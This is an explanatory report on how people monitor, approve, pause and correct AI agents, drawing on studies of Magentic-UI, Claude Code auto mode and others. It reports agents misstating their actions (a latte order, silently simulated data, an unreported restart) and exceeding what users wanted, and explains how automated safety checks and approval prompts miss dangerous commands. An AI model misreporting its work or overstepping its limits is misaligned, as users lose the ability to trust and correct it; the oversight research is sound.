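### When an agent's account doesn't match its actions

One participant in this study asked for a large latte. The agent put a medium latte in the cart but stated in its reasoning that it had added a large one. Anyone who relied on the explanation would have thought the order was correct.

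This can happen because the model outputs the explanation and the action separately. The software carries out only the action, such as clicking a button, and a basic agent loop doesn't check that the explanation matches it. A display built from the explanations will repeat any mistakes in them.

A record of the instructions is better evidence because the software creates it while carrying them out. For the latte, it might show a click on "medium", or no click on any size because the page had already selected medium. But a click can fail, or the log may identify a button only by a number. The best evidence is the state of the page afterward, in this case the drink size shown in the cart.

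*Babysitting AI Agents* likewise recommends showing evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or short video replays. Magentic-UI already collects some of this evidence. After each request, its Web Surfer returns a list of its actions and a screenshot of the final page. A display could show the user's request, the agent's explanation and the contents of the cart side by side, and highlight the difference in size.

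The same approach works for data. Bansal and colleagues asked ChatGPT to chart a public dataset of leaf measurements. ChatGPT used simulated numbers instead, because its code ran without internet access. A list of the files the code had opened would have shown that the real dataset wasn't among them.

Stated reasons are still worth showing. Eleven of the 14 participants in the coffee study looked at them when debugging, and several found them useful for understanding an action afterwards. They can explain why an agent opened a page, which a list of clicks can't. But a display should clearly distinguish the model's text from the software's own record.

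### How much detail to show

Participants in the coffee study also had trouble with both too much and too little detail. One set the agent to report as much as possible about every action and found that it produced far too much text. Another chose to show only the names of actions. When this participant asked for drinks with oat milk, the agent opened one section of the menu after another. The names alone didn't reveal its strategy, so the participant couldn't tell whether it was working properly.

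Too many updates can also hide an important one. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a company's social media and sends a notice about every draft, schedule change and statistic. Among dozens of these, the user overlooks a notice that the agent has moved a post to the same time as a sensitive event, and the post causes a backlash.

Summaries have the opposite problem. A user who sees only an average of $4.50 has no reason to doubt it. A summary such as "average of 6 prices; 2 of 8 pools skipped" is only slightly longer and exposes the error. Ordinary software can count the rows, so this summary also doesn't depend on the Coder's judgment about what to mention.

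A common compromise is to show an overview first and let the user open individual steps. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) identifies this as a recurring principle in earlier research, along with keeping each step's actions and intermediate results available. Magentic-UI's banners and XAGEN's boxes both use this overview-first approach. For it to work, the overview has to give users a reason to look further, such as a count that doesn't match or a source outside an approved list, rather than just a row of completed steps.

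Another option is to show the work inside the document the user cares about. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) presents PISTA, an agent that records each decision in the cells of a spreadsheet and lets the user step in at every stage. Sixteen people used both PISTA and a more conventional agent. With PISTA, they caught errors that, in the researchers' view, a review at the end would have missed. But they also took part in the decisions, so the display may account for only some of the benefit.

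### Several agents or tasks at once

One participant in the Magentic-UI study remarked that having to watch an agent constantly defeats much of its purpose. The problem grows when several agents work at once. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes how 14 people kept track of parallel coding agents with ordinary windows. Five split their main screen between two to four agents, which made the windows so small that details were easy to miss. Four gave each agent the full screen and switched between them. Others stacked windows or kept one main agent in view. In all these arrangements, people often missed updates when they looked away. The researchers found clear benefits in having one place to check on every agent and step in.

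Anthropic's Cowork, which works with a user's files and tools, can divide a task among several agents that run in parallel. In the version described in *Cowork, a research preview*, a sidebar shows the steps as they happen, the tools and files in use, and the outputs as the agents create them. The user follows one combined task and doesn't have to manage the agents separately. Cowork has since become part of Claude, Anthropic's general assistant, according to the company's *Claude Cowork*.

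Claude Code, Anthropic's product for programmers, has a screen called agent view, which is still a preview. According to Anthropic's documentation, it lists each independent session on its own row and by default sorts the sessions into four groups: ready for review, needing input, working and completed. The "completed" group also includes sessions that failed or that someone stopped, so the user has to check the icon on the row to tell them apart. Selecting a row opens a small panel with the agent's latest output or the question it needs answered, and the user can open the full conversation from there.

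The text in each row is mostly a summary by a small language model. While a session is working, the software also updates the row from the session's recent output, at most once every 15 seconds. The row therefore shows what the agent has written about its work, and the latte example applies here too. Helper agents that a session starts don't get their own rows. If one makes a mistake, the overview may show only that the session is still working.

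When a session proposes a change to a shared codebase, its row also shows outside evidence in the form of a link to the proposal, with a color for its current status. Anthropic tells users to check this link for the result and to review and merge the proposal when its number turns green.

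## When the system should stop and ask the user

When a task needs input, the agents stop and wait until the user responds. Some of these stops are plan approvals, where the user reads what the agents are going to do and accepts or changes it. Others are clarifying questions about something the user knows and the agents don't, such as a budget. An approval prompt asks the user to allow or block one action just before an agent takes it. (Users can also stop a run on their own initiative, which needs different controls.)

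The three stops catch different errors. In the pool example, a question such as "Do you need this year's prices?" might have kept the Web Surfer from copying a two-year-old table. Plan approval would probably not have helped, because the plan looked fine. An approval prompt would probably never have appeared, because the agents changed nothing outside the system.

### Agreeing on a plan

A misunderstanding is easier to fix before the agents have worked from it for an hour. Users may also know something about how to do the task that they left out of the request. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, a user wants to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. An agent might reasonably plan to search Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger.

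Seven of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI edited plans before work began, usually to add personal preferences. One called this their favorite part of the interface from a safety perspective. But three were disappointed that the system did not adopt their changes.

Accepting a plan gives the user only loose control over what the agents do next. One step can cover many actions, and Mozannar and colleagues often saw agents do more in a step than its description called for. If the Orchestrator makes a new plan partway through, the user has to approve that too. Three participants found this excessive when they had requested the change themselves.

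Some products ask the user to approve a plan instead of approving each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists Devin, a coding agent, among these products. The user answers one prompt instead of dozens but accepts actions that nobody has specified yet.

### Asking a clarifying question

Magentic-UI can ask the user a question before it makes a plan, for example if the request is only "book a flight", or during the run. The software treats the user as a member of the team, with a written description like those of the other agents. According to the description, the user can clarify the task, help when the team is stuck and solve CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep out automated visitors), but the Orchestrator should first do its best with the other agents.

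Developers can make the system ask more or less often by rewording the description. Mozannar and colleagues chose their wording by trying out the system informally, because they had no data on the right moment to interrupt someone. They aimed to interrupt as little as possible, but five participants wanted more questions when a request was vague. One said that an agent looking for restaurants should ask about budget and whether the user is vegan. Two preferred to get several questions at once.

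Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on Anthropic's analysis of usage data, in which Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

Questions can't prevent every misunderstanding, because the model has to notice that something is unclear before it can ask. Agents also won't ask for help after an error that causes no visible failure.

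### Magentic-UI's action guard

Before an agent acts, Magentic-UI passes the proposed action through a filter called the action guard. Developers have already given each type of action one of three labels:

| Label | Example | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | Asks the user to approve or reject it |
| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | Has a language model decide whether to ask the user |
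| Never irreversible | Scrolling a page | Carries it out without asking |

The middle label exists because the same kind of click can open a menu or pay for an order. With this label, the model can mistakenly interrupt the user about a menu or let a payment through without asking. The other two labels don't depend on a model's judgment, but they require the developer to have foreseen what each type of action can do.

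The guard checks for harm that would be hard to undo, since returning to an earlier checkpoint cannot recall a sent email. It does not test whether the action is correct. If an agent has put a medium latte in the cart instead of a large one, the guard may pause for approval before payment, but the user still has to notice the wrong size.

Six participants thought the system shouldn't have asked before adding an item to a cart, which they saw as low risk. Four specifically supported prompts before payments. Two preferred more prompts than strictly necessary, so that nothing important would happen without their approval. Four wanted to be able to change the plan when a prompt appeared, as well as approve or reject.

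*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that people consider whether they could recover from an action as well as its type. It suggests including this information in the approval prompt. It also raises the question of what a refusal means if the agent can find another way to do the same thing. A user who blocks one command for deleting a folder may not have stopped the agent from deleting the same files with a different command.

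### An experiment with simulated users

Mozannar and colleagues estimated the value of a helpful user by simulating one with a language model on 162 GAIA questions. Without a user, the agents, which ran on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, completed 30.3% of the tasks.

In one version of the experiment, the simulated user also ran on GPT-4o but had a human-written plan for solving each question. It commented on the team's plan, helped when asked and supplied an answer if the team had none. Completion rose to 51.9%. The team asked for help in only 10% of the tasks, and about once in each of those. In another version, the simulated user had no extra information but ran on o4-mini, a stronger model. Completion rose less, to 42.6%, and the team asked for help in 4.3% of the tasks.

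The requests for help explain less than half of the larger gain. The increase from 30.3% to 51.9% is about 35 more correct answers, but the team asked for help on only about 16 questions. The rest of the gain must have come from comments on the plans, answers that the simulated user supplied, or chance. The simulated user gave the final answer in 18% of the tasks, and the human-written plans often contained the correct answer. The researchers adjusted the simulated user's instructions to keep it from giving answers away, but they report that it still did so in 6% of the tasks where the team produced its own answer.

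A simulated user also responds to every request and never misses a notification. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how much differences between simulated and real users can affect results, by having 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, which volunteered more details and pushed back less. Short messages made up 29% of what people wrote, but 1% of what GPT-4o wrote when it played the customer.

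*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made an agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse than it was on hard ones. The agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user.

Mozannar and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real user can step in at any time. That is true of a user who is watching and recognizes the problem, but someone who is away from the screen or doesn't know how to solve the task may contribute less than the simulated user did.

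The experiment dates from April and May 2025, and today's best systems would need help on far fewer GAIA questions. They would still need to ask about preferences, though, because an agent can't look up a budget that the user has never mentioned.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger test of approval prompts, with real people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

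The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, an automated check built on a language model, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The testers added little to the check here, stopping only six commands that it allowed. If either a tester or the check could have blocked a command, 943 commands, or 89.6%, would have been stopped, barely more than with the check alone.

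Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans they see. The contrast suggests that people engage more with plans, which appear less often and deal with things users have opinions about. These rates don't prove how carefully people review either one, because most of the commands are probably harmless and users may reject a sound plan that isn't to their taste.

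Other evidence points to fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval of every action. In 31 of the 105, the prompt had not given the user enough information to decide.

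Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026. On October 22, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on those plans the following week.

The study has clear limits. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. Someone protecting their own files might read more carefully. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, in an announcement explaining why it was changing the default.

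Its data from real use show the same pattern. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These data are harder to interpret because a model graded the sessions, and because people who keep manual approval on may do different work from those who turn it off.

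### How the automated check decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the check. The software immediately allows some actions, such as reading files and editing those in the user's project. It sends most other actions to a model that compares them with a list of rules and the user's request. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence it.

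A quick first check flags suspicious actions, and a slower second check reviews the flagged ones. Together, they blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from ordinary work at Anthropic. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. If the checks block three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

When several agents work together, a helper agent receives its instructions from another agent, and those instructions look like the user's own to the model that screens the helper's actions. Anthropic therefore also checks the task when one agent hands it to another, while the software can still compare it with the user's request.

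The earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. If the system asked, the user could say in a few seconds whether they had agreed.

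Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the August study.

### A rule for when to ask

Asking takes up the user's time, so it should prevent more damage than it costs. As a rough rule, a prompt is worthwhile if

$$p \times D \times q > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the action is a mistake, $D$ is the damage it would do, $q$ is the chance that the user notices, and $c$ is the cost of reading the prompt. It is convenient to measure both damage and cost in minutes of the user's time.

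Suppose that an action has a 1% chance of being a mistake, that a mistake would take 200 minutes to repair, and that the prompt takes 12 seconds (0.20 minutes) to read. These numbers are invented. If the user notices 13.6% of mistakes, as the testers did overall, the prompt saves an average of

$$0.01 \times 200 \times 0.136 \approx 0.27 \text{ minutes},$$

which is more than it costs. If the user notices only 5%, it saves 0.10 minutes and isn't worth showing. The break-even point is 10%.

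The chance that the user notices a dangerous action also depends on how many prompts came before. If people pay less attention after each prompt, asking about a harmless action has a second drawback, because it makes them more likely to miss the next dangerous one. Removing prompts about harmless actions could therefore make the remaining ones more useful.

The same rule shows when a person should look at an action that an automated check has already allowed. In the August study, the check missed a dangerous command and the tester stopped it in only six of 1,053 cases. With the same 1% chance of a mistake and 12 seconds of reading, a prompt after the check would pay only if

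$$0.01 \times D \times \frac{6}{1{,}053} > 0.20,$$

which means damage of more than about 3,500 minutes, or 58 hours. Few steps in an ordinary task could do that much harm, but deleting a company's customer records could. A user who saw only a few such prompts would probably also notice more than the testers did, which would bring the threshold down.

### Making the prompt more informative

Prompts can also be more useful if users can tell what they are approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that most prompts in released products show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script.

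Sometimes a clear description of an action is not enough for the user to decide whether to approve it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices several steps earlier.

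They tested four kinds of prompt with 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
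| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last version stated the combined effect in plain words, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and linked to the steps that showed this. Its difference from the full log could be due to chance, but its difference from the short description is much larger. It still didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

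By the rule above, the extra reading could be worthwhile. Volunteers spent 17 more seconds on the organized version than on the short description and caught 31 percentage points more of the unsafe requests. For an action with an expected damage of two minutes, as in the invented example, catching more of them would save about 37 seconds. But these volunteers only had to review requests, and half of the requests were unsafe. Even with the short description they stopped 45% of the unsafe ones, more than three times the share in the Claude Code study, so a busy user would probably gain less.

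### Placing checks in a long run

An agent can also stop to ask whether its work so far is correct, even when it isn't about to do anything risky. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven of eight people who tried three existing agents disliked having to wait until the end to check the result. The paper then introduces a model that schedules these checks to minimize the total time needed to finish the task correctly.

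The model balances the time spent on checks against the time lost by finding errors late. When users find an error, they look through the steps since the last check, correct the first wrong one, and wait while the agent redoes everything from there. Suppose a task has eight steps of 20 seconds each and the agent makes a mistake at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. With a check after step 4, it redoes three, which takes 60 seconds. A mistake in the last step takes 20 seconds to redo either way, so the time spent on the earlier check would be wasted. The model calculates the time spent checking and redoing steps for every possible error, weights it by how likely each error is, and works backward from the end of the task to find the best places to stop. It puts checks closer together where steps are less reliable.

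In a test with 48 people, the planned checks cut the average task time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. They cut it by about 29% when the error came early, made little difference when it came in the middle, and added 4.5% when it came late. Most participants (81%) preferred the planned checks to a single check at the end.

The test used prepared runs with errors the researchers had chosen. The model also assumes that anyone who checks a wrong result will notice the error, which means setting $q$ to 1 in the rule. That assumption may be reasonable for a shopping cart with a missing item, but not for a plausible wrong answer such as the pool average.

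### When a person should decide

Automated checks make the most sense for frequent, routine actions, which would tire a user who had to review each one. Most of the time, the check can run without interrupting the user. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that its automated check leads to at least one interruption in only about 7% of chats.

The case for human approval is strongest when the damage would be large and permanent, or when the decision depends on what the user meant, which an automated check can only infer from the conversation. Anthropic doesn't present auto mode as a replacement for careful human review in such cases, and still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business runs on). Software can combine the two approaches by letting the check handle routine actions and asking the user only before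 payments, deletions, messages to other people and similar steps.

A well-timed prompt is not enough on its own. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that people can step in effectively only if they know what the system can and can't do, can see what it is doing, and have real control over it. They draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. Companies often add ways to intervene without meeting these conditions, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of an agent's work.

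More reliable agents can make failures harder to catch, because people who rarely see one stop looking. If something then goes wrong, the user who clicked "approve" may take the blame for a problem they had no practical way to spot. Passi and Singh call such users "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

They want companies that build agents to let users trace each part of a result back to the steps that produced it. They also want organizations that adopt agents to give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop a run. They would keep some interruptions, because these give people a chance to question an action before it does harm. Their evidence comes mainly from specialists in one field, who have colleagues and established methods to check against. Someone who uses an agent at home has neither, and depends more on the product's default settings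 for when the agent should ask.

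## Pausing a run, correcting it and resuming

In the pool example, no approval prompt would appear when the Coder skips two rows, so a user who notices the mistake has to stop the agents. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) recommended that users always be able to shut an agent down gracefully. For debugging, a pause is more useful than a shutdown because the work can continue afterward, but it is harder to build. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* calls current support for steering weak.

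### What a pause stops

A pause can take effect at different moments, and the choice determines what happens to an action that is already under way:

| When the pause takes effect | What happens to the current action | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| At once | The software cuts it off | It may have taken effect without leaving a result in the log |
| After the current tool call | It finishes, and the log shows the result | The user has to wait, and one more action goes through |
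| At the next message between agents | It finishes, along with any others in the same request | Several more actions may go through |

Stopping a calculation immediately is usually harmless, but stopping a purchase is riskier. If the Web Surfer has just clicked "Place order", closing the connection doesn't cancel the order, and the shop may charge the card while the agent's log shows no confirmation. Waiting a few seconds for the click to finish would at least let the user see what happened.

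Some stop controls don't fully stop the agents. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks with small programs without a language model, so any failure had to come from the framework. Some actions took effect after the framework had reported the run as canceled or timed out.

A pause may also fail to stop agents that are working in parallel. Five of the six frameworks can pause for approval before an action, but in all five the pause held only the branch that had asked for approval, while an action in a parallel branch went ahead. For example, if one agent asks whether to send an email while another submits a form, the form could be submitted while the user is still reading about the email. This happens only when the agents start both actions together. On a benchmark of realistic customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so Khan describes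 the everyday risk as latent. Still, a pause button for a whole team has to stop every branch, and the display should show which agents have stopped.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. High-risk systems include those used for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. An assistant that orders pizza normally wouldn't be covered. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving it to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 at the latest for regulated products.

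### Sending a message without stopping the run

Users can often correct an agent while it keeps working. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents on cloud services and personal devices, distinguishes three kinds of message. A reply answers a question from the agent. A steering instruction changes what the agent does next in its current turn. A turn is the work the agent does between a user message and its next stop. A queued message is a request for another turn later.

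The software applies a steering instruction only at a safe point, such as between two actions, and reports whether it accepted the instruction. Steering doesn't undo anything the agent has already done. If an instruction arrives too late for the current turn, the software doesn't queue it, so the user has to send it again.

Claude Code makes a similar distinction, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A message sent during a run waits until the current tool calls finish, and the agent often reads it within the same turn. An interruption discards the rest of the turn, and the agent may have to work out some things again. The handbook recommends interrupting only when the agent crosses a boundary the user has set. For smaller corrections, it suggests telling the agent that it doesn't need to restart, because it may otherwise throw away finished work.

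### Choosing a form of correction

The user also has to decide which agents should receive the correction. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) presents a coding assistant that lets the user send a message to any one running agent, including a helper working in parallel with others. Messaging one agent directly is quick, and no other agent can garble the message while relaying it, but the rest of the team may not learn about it. If the user tells only the Coder that all eight pools must count, the Orchestrator may still accept an average of six. Messaging every agent avoids this, but it takes up space in each agent's context, and two agents may both try to fix the same problem.

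Editing the plan works better when the mistake is in a step that hasn't started. The user could add a step to look up the two missing prices before the Coder calculates the average. But the edit doesn't remove what the agents have already collected, so the two-year-old prices would stay in the table unless the new plan also told the Web Surfer to replace them.

The third option is to do part of the work by hand. When a user steps in during a Magentic-UI run, the software immediately gives them control of the agents' browser. They can type a password, choose a seat or solve a CAPTCHA, then send a message to resume. While the user is in control, the interface reminds them to tell the agents about any changes.

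The reminder is important because the agents can see the page but not what the user did to it. Suppose the Web Surfer has noted the price of a Monday ticket, and the user changes the date to Saturday. The next screenshot shows Saturday's price, but Monday's is still in the agent's context, and the agent has no instruction to discard it. The user can give one with a message such as "I changed the date to Saturday, so ignore the earlier price." Software could also record the user's clicks and edits and add them to the agent's context.

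### What happens when the user changes the agent's work

An agent may mishandle a user's change even when the user announces it. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding agents, which often share files with their users. Users made changes in 59% of the real coding sessions analyzed in the paper.

Nine models tried to fix 200 software problems, first on their own and then with a simulated user. Up to three times in a run, when an agent reached the important part of the code, the simulated user inserted a small, plausible but wrong edit and sent a message about it. The share of problems solved fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points. GPT 5.5 lost 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, while the worst-affected model lost 16.5. The two strongest models were less steady on longer work, losing nothing on one set of 25 longer tasks but 8 and 10 points on another.

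Tan and colleagues also tested four of the models with the edit alone, without a message announcing it. This silent edit lowered their results by 1 to 9.5 points. When a message announced the edit, one model did slightly better than with the silent edit and the other three did slightly worse. The agents apparently needed to inspect and retest the changed code, and the message often didn't lead them to do that. Among runs that failed on problems the model had previously solved, 63.3% ended with the user's faulty code still active.

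When the simulated user made small changes that fit the task, the average result across seven models moved by only 0.1 points, so being edited was not a problem in itself. The main test rewards an agent for overruling its user, but a user making a valid correction wants the agent to follow it. The test is therefore better evidence of whether agents check changes than of whether they follow them.

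### Restoring the run and checking what has changed

Before a paused run can continue, the software has to restore the information the agents had. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on research projects that run for 12 to 24 hours, saves the whole transcript after each turn and feeds it back to the model when the run resumes. If the run crashed during a tool call, the transcript contains the call but no result. The software has to handle this gap before the agent continues, because the transcript doesn't show whether the action happened.

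Restoration can also fail without a warning. The researchers found that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sometimes started a new conversation after repeated internal errors without reporting a problem, then carried on with none of its earlier context. A user can test for this by asking the agent to state the task and the last completed step before it does anything else.

*Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examined the published code of agent systems and found that, of those that pause for human input, two in five lose the paused run if the server restarts. Long waits are common enough for this to matter. In the 35,037 coding sessions studied in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), idle periods ranged from seconds to hours and included overnight pauses.

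During a long pause, a flight may sell out, a website may log the user out, or a colleague may edit the same file. Even a perfectly restored context will contain the old facts. LangChain, which develops the agent framework LangGraph, therefore tells developers to reread outside information such as prices, stock levels and policies after a long interruption, before the agent changes anything.

### Avoiding repeated actions

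The software also has to avoid doing the same thing twice. LangGraph shows how easily this can happen. A program in LangGraph is divided into nodes, each of which is a piece of code that performs one part of the work. A developer can call a function named `interrupt` anywhere inside a node, with the following result:

1. LangGraph stops the node, saves the state of the run and passes a question to the user.
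2. The run waits for as long as necessary.
3. When the user answers, the program calls LangGraph with the answer and an identifier for the saved run.
4. LangGraph starts the node again from its first line. When it reaches the `interrupt` call, it supplies the user's answer and continues to the next line.

Code before the interrupt runs again when the run resumes, as LangChain's documentation states. Khan confirmed this in tests of both the Python and JavaScript versions, where an action placed before the pause happened twice.

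A LangGraph node might book a restaurant table, ask the user to confirm the time, and then send invitations. After the user confirms, LangGraph runs the booking code again, so the user may end up with two tables. If the node pauses $k$ times, the code before the first pause runs $k + 1$ times.

LangChain recommends placing such actions after the interrupt or in a separate node. Developers can also make them idempotent, meaning that repeating them has no further effect. Setting the size of an existing booking to four people is idempotent, but creating a new booking isn't. Users usually can't tell which method the developer chose, so it is sensible to check the order history or sent messages after resuming.

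Khan (2026) tested five frameworks in *Resume Means Resume* and found that no two behaved alike. LangGraph can save the results of individual tasks and reuse them after an interrupt, but it repeated some recorded work after a crash. CrewAI repeated completed actions when it restored a run, contrary to its documentation. When Khan had several processes answer the same pending question at the same time, the action nearly always ran once for each process. A similar fault could send a payment twice if a double click on "approve" reached two servers.

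### How much work a correction can save

The alternative to resuming is to start again with a better request, which avoids stale context but repeats everything. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, argue that the best choice depends on what the agents have already done. They sort actions into four groups:

- **Idempotent:** the agent can safely repeat it, such as reading a page.
- **Reversible:** the agent can undo it completely, such as adding an item to a cart.
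- **Compensable:** the agent can make up for it at a cost, such as canceling a booking for a fee.
- **Irreversible:** nothing can undo it, such as sending an email.

The examples here are illustrations, and an action's group can depend on the service. Zhai and colleagues prove that if a correction conflicts with a compensable action, no method can avoid the cost. If it conflicts with an irreversible one, no method can fully satisfy the new request. They also built a method that revises a run in progress by keeping the steps that still fit. In their tests, its results were as good as a full restart's, and it wasted about a tenth as many completed steps.

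The pool task is mostly reading and calculating, so a correction takes only time. The user has much more to gain by stepping in early when the task is booking a trip with nonrefundable tickets.

Corrections also create work for the servers that run the model, because they may still be producing text for the old request. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) describes a way to cancel the old request but reuse the computation that still applies. This method cut the wait for the first new output by a median of 17.1%.

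### How models respond to late corrections

A model has to change course when it receives new information, which can be harder once it has done a lot of work. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They stopped the models between 10% and 90% of the way through math and programming problems. Depending on the test, they then forced an immediate answer, asked the model to hurry, or changed a detail of the problem.

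Changing a detail caused the largest losses, with accuracy falling by up to 60% when the update came late. In one problem, the user corrected a range of scores to start at 1 instead of 0. The model treated the correction as suspect because it contradicted the original wording. This response accounted for about 80% of the errors after updates that came 30% of the way through. Adding a sentence in the model's voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user, fixed this on the two easier math sets. It helped less with harder math and programming.

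Asking a model to hurry could also make its answers worse. On harder problems, some models stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. When forced to answer early, models sometimes continued reasoning inside the answer, which made it up to ten times longer than usual. A user who wants a quick result may therefore do better to ask what the agent has found so far.

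Models still usually wrote less in total when a run was corrected with the added sentence than when it was restarted. The main results come from open models, because commercial services don't let researchers insert text into a model's reasoning. The problems also didn't involve tools or websites.

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested agents on 165 website tasks. By default, a message arrived about 60% of the way through and added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the six models. When the message added a requirement, it completed about 55% of the tasks, compared with 13% when it never received the message. When the message corrected a mistake, the figures were 54% and 2%. The weakest model completed about 23% of the tasks with added requirements.

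Most of the improvement came within ten actions of the message, and the average number of actions hardly changed, so the agents generally weren't starting over. Zou and colleagues compared these runs with ones that never received the new information, so their results show that a correction is worth sending, but not how much better the agents would have done with the full request from the beginning.

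In one of their examples, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the map's form, so its answer described the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the form, recalculated the route and then answered. As with the latte order, the user has to check the page, not the agent's message.

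Both experiments used mostly models from 2025, and current models may cope better. The two strongest models had small losses in the main *SWE-Touch* test, which is some evidence for this, although their results on longer tasks were mixed.

### Why people stepped in while using Magentic-UI

Mozannar and colleagues studied how 12 people used these controls in Magentic-UI, choosing tasks likely to require checking and intervention. After an introduction and a practice task, participants described their thoughts aloud while they ran the pizza, recipe and aquarium tasks. They then filled in questionnaires and were interviewed. The system received a favorable usability score of 74.58, but only five participants agreed that they would like to use it frequently.

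Eight participants stepped in because the system was slow or otherwise frustrating, and seven because they thought it had made a mistake. One agent took Monday prices when the user had asked for a weekend day. Another looked for hotels in a blog post instead of on a booking site. Some participants also wanted to make certain decisions or enter private information themselves, and one took over the browser out of curiosity about something related to the task.

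A slow run can be a warning sign. In a separate test on website tasks, Magentic-UI took a median of 114 seconds when it succeeded and 237 seconds when it failed, probably because it kept trying different approaches on the tasks it failed. Some successful runs are also slow, so a long wait is a good reason to check the display but doesn't prove that something is wrong.

Ten of the 12 participants changed part of the plan while the agents were working, but the system didn't take up changes from three of them. One of the three complained that it seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do". The study counts participants rather than individual changes, so the share of changes the system ignored is unknown. Two people took over to solve CAPTCHAs themselves, but the CAPTCHAs still rejected them.

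Four participants wanted to correct a completed step and rerun the task from there, especially if the mistake had happened while they were looking at something else. Pausing can't do this because it only stops the run at its current point. By the time the user notices that the agent chose Monday, the agent may already have used the price in three later steps. Returning to the earlier choice requires a saved checkpoint.

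### How often people interrupt Claude Code

Usage data cover far more people but are weaker evidence of what each person was thinking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

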